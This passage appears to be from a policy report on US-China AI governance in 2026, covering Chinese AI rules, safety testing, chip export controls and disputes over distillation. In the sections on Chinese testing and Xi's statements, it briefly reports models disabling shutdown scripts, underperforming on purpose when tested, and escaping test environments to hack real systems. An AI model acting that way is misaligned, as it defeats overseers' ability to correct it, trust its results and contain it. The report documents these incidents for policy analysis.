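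| Ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Ethics committees; expert review of some high-risk work | Several ministries | Harm to people's health, emotions and behaviour |
| AI companions | In force July 2026 | Safety assessments; limits on emotional dependence | CAC and four other bodies | Consumer harm, content |
| Agents | Policy issued May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and reverse improper actions | CAC, economic planner, industry ministry | Loss of control, security |

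The Party began to regulate AI seriously in 2021, and Sheehan writes that its first concern was to stop the technology from disrupting censorship. Officials call their method "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow rule quickly, leave the details to technical standards that companies help to write, and reuse that rule's tools in the next one. The labelling measures, which build on the deepfake rules in this way, require a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's data, which platforms can check.

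The Cybersecurity Law is the only full statute in the table, and its AI article is the least demanding for companies. The article commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks, but it adds no new binding duties, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out. However, the amendment raised the largest fines for serious network failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which apply to AI companies as to any other network operator.

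The companion rules are much stricter. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer service, work assistants or education. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine and, if users show signs of dependence, remind them of the time every two hours. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. The rules also ban content that incites subversion, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past.

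*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-built agents from their chatbots before the rules' July 15 deadline. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao was also suspending agent features. The fines are too small to explain these withdrawals, since the highest is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. A company with millions of users has far more reason to fear losing its service or its place in app stores. Regulators can order a service to stop, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that lack the required assessment.

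Companies influence the rules. Concordia AI notes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the final text dropped requirements that would have been hard to meet on a large scale, but strengthened its protection of children.

Of Beijing's AI rules, the agent policy of May 2026 comes closest to addressing the risks that worry American safety researchers. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asks developers to get better at discovering, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides by itself and should have the final say. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, adds that officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Until it is finished, companies have goals but no test of whether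 they have met them. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, believes the standard would be the first in the world.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, which Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) summarises. An injured person must normally show that the company was at fault. Product liability applies only to AI in a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car, so it does not cover chatbots. The firm also doubts that Chinese experts agree on the need for a general AI law, which may explain why the government keeps promising one but has not passed it.

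### A chatbot from training to release

A company in China can train a general-purpose chatbot without getting permission or reporting how much computing power it uses. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, though privacy and data laws still apply (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026). A company planning a public release still has to prepare during training, because regulators will later want to know that it obtained its data lawfully and screened out banned material.

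When the model is ready, the company asks it thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. Sheehan's examples are "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of the questions acceptably. The company then files the results through the local branch of the CAC and waits for a response.

In 2023 the wait lasted several months for some companies, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan thinks the process has since become more streamlined because officials have learned a lot from meeting with developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 filed services as of October 31, including 133 added in September and October. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model completes a simpler registration with the local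 office, and 955 apps had been registered this way. Foreign carmakers use this route. Mercedes-Benz's assistant in China, for example, runs on a ByteDance model, because a foreign model that serves the Chinese public directly must meet the same rules or risk being blocked.

The Hangzhou company can now open its chatbot to the public. It labels what the chatbot generates, and anyone who builds an app on the model must display the model's name and filing number. If the company adds a companion character, it must assess that feature before launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

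Police may inspect an AI model after a company files or registers it. On December 6, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on that year's inspections. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used their training data, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况*. Over 200 services had not met basic cybersecurity requirements. One leading developer had left the hiring and training of its data labellers entirely to a contractor, which the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) also reported. The bureau warned companies that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is safe.

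Officials inspect companies and publish unflattering findings. But the failures were widespread among services that had already passed through the CAC's filing procedure, which suggests that filing relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. The filing test rewards making a model say fewer wrong things, and the bureau also complained that most operators spend their effort on that.

### What nobody has to check

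The Hangzhou company could complete all these steps without finding out whether its model can break into a corporate network or help someone make a biological weapon. The question bank would not show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The company could also use the model internally for months before filing. If it published the model's weights, its chatbot filing would not limit what foreign users did with them.

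The police findings cover rumours, fraud, leaked data, faulty access controls and attacks that trick a model through its input, so they do not fill these gaps. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after meetings in China in summer 2026, concluded that the authorities still cared mainly about content and information security, and much less about catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control.

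The US government offers AI developers a hacking test that no federal law requires them to take, while the Chinese government requires them to take a test that mostly concerns politics and social harm. Neither country has national rules that stop a company from releasing a model because it is too dangerous. Both also have trouble deciding who would check the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China's many ministries face a problem similar to that of the American agencies.

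Sheehan points out that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones during four years of heavy regulation. He adds that the regulation did not cause this, and that talent, capital and computing power mattered more. His evidence is strong against the claim that any binding rule means losing to China. It shows little about how compulsory tests for dangerous abilities would affect American companies, because China has not imposed such tests.

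Trump's remark about Xi is also partly true. The CAC answers to Xi through the Party, so the same leadership writes the rules, enforces them and can change them quickly. The Party can come much closer than any company in China to doing whatever it likes, and no independent court or legislature can stop it.

### What Chinese laboratories test for

Little compels Chinese laboratories to test for severe risks, so testing is up to them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish how they would handle such risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done so, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic safety pledges. The best Chinese example was the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a plan with Concordia AI for managing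 frontier risks, along with its own test results.

At least one company has since done more. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and let vetted security partners examine it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. The American companies can keep that restriction for as long as they want, whereas Z.ai could no longer restrict access once it released the weights.

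Independent tests have had mixed results. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates frontier models independently of their developers. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published both findings. Also in August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AISI, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it. American models have also escaped from tests, and in July OpenAI's agents caused a real intrusion at the model repository Hugging Face.

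Some Chinese institutions are raising their standards. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a major state-backed testing body had expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks. ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot has limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Still, Asia Society's visitors found that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than research. Several of the people they met blamed American chip restrictions for leaving too little computing power for tests. Tests do use scarce chips, but these companies also want the restrictions lifted, and publishing a risk policy takes almost no computing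 power.

### Xi's language in 2026

Xi spoke about AI more often and in more detail in 2026 than before. In January he warned about loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies. On July 17, in his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". According to Arcesati, this speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Xi also called for laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

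At the White House on September 24, Xi used the phrases that have since become standard. He said the two countries should keep AI under human control, take a "people-centered approach" and use AI for good, according to Li and Zhao's report for the state-run Global Times, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). He also said they should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. In his public address, which News India Times (2026) quotes at length, Xi accepted that the two countries compete but wanted the competition to be healthy, "a race of catching up with one another" in which nobody has to lose. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on November 19, he asked for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets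 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Some observers take these words as a sign of real concern. The strongest evidence for this is in technical documents. The first version of the safety framework, in September 2024, already acknowledged that future AI might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the regulator's website that the framework aimed to protect humanity's long-term survival. Version 3.0 describes incidents that have already happened, in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment to hack real systems. On September 1, 2026,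 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about models that do this.

The Party also has its own reason to worry about AI systems that ignore instructions, since it does not tolerate rival centres of power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials saw the safety of China's underlying models as a distant problem when they lagged, but stopped seeing it that way as the models approached the frontier. Her argument fits the pattern described in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), in which the balance between growth and control shifts with China's view of its own strength.

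A less generous interpretation is that Xi's wording serves diplomacy, while "safety" at home mostly means political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its AI policy, and that parts of what the state calls safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The content rules are good evidence for this, as is the framework, which lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI and, as the South Korean site OhmyNews (2026) notes, threats to the state's ideological security. Draft data rules from November 2026 would forbid AI companies from generating content that runs against "mainstream values", the Hong Kong news agency ET Net (2026) reported. Xi also has a diplomatic motive, since China wants developing countries to adopt its models and its ideas about governance.

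Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Lu leaves open whether the new attention to safety is opportunistic. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about models with goals of their own. She cites an essay, published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's July speech, in which human control had the broader meaning of preserving human judgement and power.

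The release date of version 3.0 of the framework is common but weak evidence for the diplomatic interpretation. It came out on September 14, ten days before the White House summit, and looks like preparation for it. But the first two versions also came out in September, in years without such a summit.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two interpretations better than either one alone. Chinese regulators seem to worry about agents that exceed their instructions, a problem that AI Plus will soon bring into factories and offices. They have shown much less interest in superintelligence. Beijing also held back products in 2023 when the rules were not ready, though its concern then was what chatbots might say. The mandatory standard for agents will be better evidence than speeches, because officials will have to decide which behaviour fails the test and whether a leading Chinese company must delay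 a product over it.

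## Chips, model copying and the contest for foreign customers

Foreign companies can buy American AI as chips, as rented computing time, or as answers from a finished model. During 2026 the US government restricted all three for Chinese companies, and in June it briefly blocked foreigners everywhere from using one company's best models. Over the same period it was trying to sell more American AI abroad. Beijing objected to the restrictions but kept Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell them. Officials in both capitals disagree among themselves about when to treat AI as a product and when to treat it as a strategic asset, and the rules have changed as one camp or the other has gained influence.

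### How chip controls are meant to work

Pretraining, the long training run in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text and code, takes the most computing power. Post-training, which refines how the model does particular tasks, takes less. After release, every answer to a customer also uses computing power. A company short of advanced chips therefore has to train smaller models or train them more slowly, and it can serve fewer people.

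Moonshot's Kimi K2 model went straight to the top of global leaderboards in July 2025, but a few days later the company acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. The chip shortage also helps explain why Chinese companies release open-weight models, since a hosting service such as Hugging Face, based in New York, can run a downloaded model on Nvidia chips that the developer cannot easily get.

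Chips are much easier to control than models because few companies can make the best chips and customs officers can count them. As the technology editor of Semafor put it, "you can't stop software at the border". The Commerce Department compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

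### From the 2022 ban to the H200

The October 2022 controls restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. They also limited the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip plants, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) explains. The rules cover many products made outside the United States with American technology, so Washington can regulate a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

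Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell just under the limits, including the H800. Officials took about a year to ban them, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. DeepSeek later said it had used H800s to train the model that shook American markets in January 2025. "You can't control what's already there," Jimmy Goodrich of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, told Swanson and Tobin in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* Goodrich thought a faster ban would have made DeepSeek's work harder.

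In October 2023 the department dropped its measure of how fast chips communicate with each other and added a measure of computing density, so that buyers could not get round the rule with many small chips. It also extended the licence requirement to any company, anywhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In its last days, Joe Biden's administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled the trained parameters of advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule, but they did not replace it for eighteen months.

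Chips also became part of trade negotiations. Washington restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. Beijing saw the reversal as a sign of good faith in the talks, according to Hindustan Times' *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S.*

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms the following month. The BIS rule requires a US laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen the people who use the chips remotely. The seller must also show that the computing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. Shortly before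 the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

The administration argues that the H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain banned, and that selling it keeps revenue and jobs in America. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, replied that the sales threaten the US lead. The testing and the ban on military use are meant to address security. The Treasury's 25% share does not address it, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to a rival. The fee also gives the government a financial reason to approve licences that its security officials might want to refuse.

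### Why China bought so few

By mid-May 2026, no H200s had reached the cleared buyers. Communist Party restrictions on purchases held up the orders even after Commerce had reportedly issued licences, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The security hawks whom Lizzi C. Lee described had prevailed over the laboratories.

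Their fear of dependence was reasonable. Washington had banned and unbanned the H20 within about three months, and a company that builds its systems around an American chip risks losing access if the policy changes again. Beijing also has an industry to protect. It has put nearly $100 billion into a semiconductor fund since 2014, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. When Alibaba buys an H200, Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, loses a sale. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that Beijing felt less urgency about winning relief from the controls as its own industry advanced.

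Chinese laboratories could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Beijing could therefore refuse the H200 without cutting its best companies off from Nvidia. The rental option became much more limited in November.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that as sales of restricted chips to China collapsed, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China. Others stayed in local data centres, whose operators sold computing time to Chinese customers. This appeared to be legal, because BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. In May 2026 BIS addressed a related loophole by confirming that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced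 chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

BIS released the new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. These are its main licence requirements:

| What needs a licence | Where | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies from China and other listed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power | Anywhere outside the US | Systems used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement |
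| Shipping advanced chips, or servers that contain them, whoever will use them | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
| Shipping the same items | United Arab Emirates | Deals that involve only companies with prior US approval |

The first row covers customers from 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The Emirates requirement appears in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

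The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. That is low for a training project, and the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. A Chinese developer also cannot easily avoid it by having a foreign company train models for it, because that training counts too. If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

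Operators who had no part in importing the chips are also liable, and American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt from the rental limit. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The new rule seems inconsistent with the H200 policy. The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100, so each of the ten cleared companies could import roughly a hundred times as much computing power as it can now rent abroad before the limit applies. The difference could be justified by the conditions and fee attached to H200 sales, and by the fact that the chips rented in Southeast Asia are often better, but it probably has more to do with who wrote the rules. BIS is part of the Commerce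 Department, yet it described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under attack in Congress for lax enforcement.

A scandal at Nvidia added to the pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's leading opponent of chip controls, briefly resigned in November after reports of affairs, including one with a businesswoman. The US suspects her of being a Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, though Huang disputes the suspicion and Beijing rejects it. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in Biden's White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

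The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now also says that renting more than half of a data centre's capacity to a Chinese company has required a licence since 2023, and it invites companies that did so to report themselves. Operators who relied on its earlier advice have good grounds for complaint.

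Beijing responded within a day. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reported that the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for applying American law to other countries' business.

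Beijing's objection to using exports as a weapon is hard to take as a principle, because China does the same. It restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and motors, in reply to American tariffs, and in May 2026 those exports were still about half their level before the restrictions. Beijing's complaint about third countries is stronger, because a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese customer may break no Malaysian law.

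### What the controls have cost Chinese laboratories

Moonshot rents the computing power on which it trains and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the interval to stretch to a year or more. A person who knows its operations thought K4 might then slip to the middle of 2027, and did not think capacity inside China could make up the shortfall. Moonshot has also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

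Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, Z.ai says, performs like a model three or four times its size.

These estimates come from unnamed people, and most describe what might happen under a rule that is only weeks old. The rule cannot be the main reason Z.ai missed its date, since the rule took effect on November 19. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against copying. Moonshot's forecast assumes a total loss of access, which would happen only if BIS refused every licence and the company found no capacity below the threshold. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies, and plans to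 ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

Some effects of the controls came sooner. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare computing capacity. That surplus shows that the controls hurt sellers as well as buyers.

The damage varies among Chinese companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term and companies that have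 already adapted to Chinese chips to have a head start.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many hard questions and trains the student on the useful answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to improve an Alibaba model, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. An expensive answer can be reused in training many times. The student does not acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs chips for pretraining, but fewer of them.

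Chip controls therefore make distillation more attractive. The technique is common everywhere and is not itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and neither company offers its services in China, so a Chinese laboratory that collects outputs on a large scale usually has to disguise its identity.

American accusations of model copying grew through 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, officials accused the company of exploiting Anthropic's Fable and threatened sanctions. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges,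 which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests so that an American company cannot tell where they come from, and teams of developers that bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them. They say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

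China's government has given two responses that are hard to reconcile. In July the Commerce Ministry denied that there was any evidence against Chinese companies, but also argued that distillation is common and that American companies do it to Chinese models, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry offered no evidence for its charge against American companies. In September it again called distillation "a common practice" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any suppression of Chinese companies, AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported.

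The Chinese position was less absolute in private. According to a US official, Chinese officials told their American counterparts at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have also asked their own ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

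Chinese developers clearly distil American models, since Reuters found them describing it in their own papers. The evidence that the government knew is weaker. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found official policies encouraging distillation as a technique, but none directing companies to distil American models.

The main dispute is over how much of China's progress distillation explains, and the advisory does not settle it. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet the models they list as its sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3, but there was little time to do so. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a few days before the June suspension and restored it on July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. That left under three weeks, enough to improve a model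 in post-training but not to build one. The Commerce Ministry emphasized such short intervals, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in its architecture. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

American officials have made conflicting statements about distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us", and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios. If they are right, distillation threatens American companies' profits more than American leadership. Copying can still matter for security, because a rival a few months behind may soon have the same hacking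 tools.

Bessent has put sanctions and the Entity List, the register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, "on the table", as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reported. AI companies' own defences seem to have had more effect so far. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models after finding Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to distil. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but customers wrongly flagged as distillers would also get worse answers without knowing why.

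### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026, Washington ordered that foreigners be barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restricting finished models as it restricts chips. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards separating Fable, the public version, from the more capable Mythos. Amazon and other companies had warned them of this, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic called the weaknesses "minor" and the order a misunderstanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company also thought the order disproportionate, and describes it as a reversal of policy. Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic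 agreed to look for such risks and deal with them.

The danger had little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could misuse a model without working safeguards just as a foreign one could. But export law was the strongest tool available, and its restrictions depend on who is foreign. The November rule then removed the Diffusion Rule's control on trained parameters, so the US has no general licence requirement for exporting models. Commerce can still impose one on a single company by letter, as it did in June.

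### The two offers to other countries

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on July 23, 2025. The order called for groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. Government lenders can help finance them. The idea is that a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American systems will keep buying them instead of Chinese ones. Trump also sought closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan at a summit in November, the day after BIS released its rule.

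China's offer starts with open-weight models, which are free to download and which local companies can adapt to their own languages. Beijing has built a diplomatic programme around these models. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, it presented a global governance plan that called for an international open-source community, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships show diplomatic reach, but they are little evidence of how much any of the 28 will buy or build.

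Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that the real winners would be the companies that install AI in factories, connect the data and collect annual fees. On that view, a free model helps sell other things, much as the American package does.

Each offer is weak where the other is strong. The American one has the best models and chips, but buyers depend on Washington's continued permission. Since November, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have required a licence unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. A Malaysian firm now has a harder time running its own data centre in Malaysia than an American firm does. This may suit American cloud companies, but it makes the American offer less attractive to governments that want control over their own systems.

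Open-weight models avoid that dependence, but China has few advanced chips to spare, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US export rules. Chinese developers must also pass China's political tests for public chatbots, which can affect what their models say about China. A developer may also stop publishing its best weights once they are worth more as a paid service.

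Customers can also combine the two offers. A company in Jakarta or São Paulo can run Qwen on Nvidia chips and buy Claude for the hardest work, and many customers will have no reason to choose a side. American companies also use both countries' models. China's Commerce Ministry pointed out that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

### Do the controls buy time for safety?

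The argument for chip controls as a safety measure is that they slow Chinese developers, which gives American developers a longer lead and lets them test more carefully before release. There is decent evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers, including Moonshot's and Z.ai's schedules and the cancellation of a $150 million contract over the rules. It is harder to tell how much of the American lead is due to the controls, since money and talent also contribute.

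There is very little evidence for the third step, that any time the controls create would be used for safety. In May the White House cut its proposed review of new models from 90 days to 30 because it feared losing the lead, and nobody in the administration has offered to lengthen the review now that Chinese releases may slip. American developers have competed as hard with one another as with China, so OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic even if Moonshot fell a year behind. No American law or agreement requires anyone to use the extra time for safety.

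Huang has opposed the controls for years, arguing that they deprive American companies of a huge market and push China to build its own chips. Chinese commentators broadly agree with the second claim, but the history only partly supports it. China set up its semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and Beijing turned down H200s when it could have had them. Selling China more chips in 2026 did not persuade it to slow its own programme. The controls have probably given Chinese laboratories, which would rather use Nvidia chips, a reason to help Huawei improve. But four years in, Chinese factories still struggle to supply enough computing power for training, so the controls have not yet proved self-defeating.

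Chan thinks the controls have both effects, first widening the gap and later making China less vulnerable to foreign supply. If he is right, the controls lose value as Huawei's chips improve, and there is limited time to use them to allow time for careful testing or to trade them for a Chinese commitment. MLex reported that Beijing already felt less urgency about relief in May, which suggests that the chance to trade them may be disappearing faster.

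Controls may also remove a reason to cooperate. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted before the September summit that talks would yield "toothless" clauses because Washington would not compromise on access to technology, which China cared about most. Beijing complained that the November rule broke the understandings between Trump and Xi, but the two still met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. China has reasons to fear AI accidents and uncontrolled agents regardless of its access to Nvidia chips. Controls are more likely to harm agreements that need inspections or shared technical information, because Chinese officials would have to open laboratories to a government that is openly trying to keep those laboratories short of chips.

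## The Pentagon's AI drive and its dispute with Anthropic

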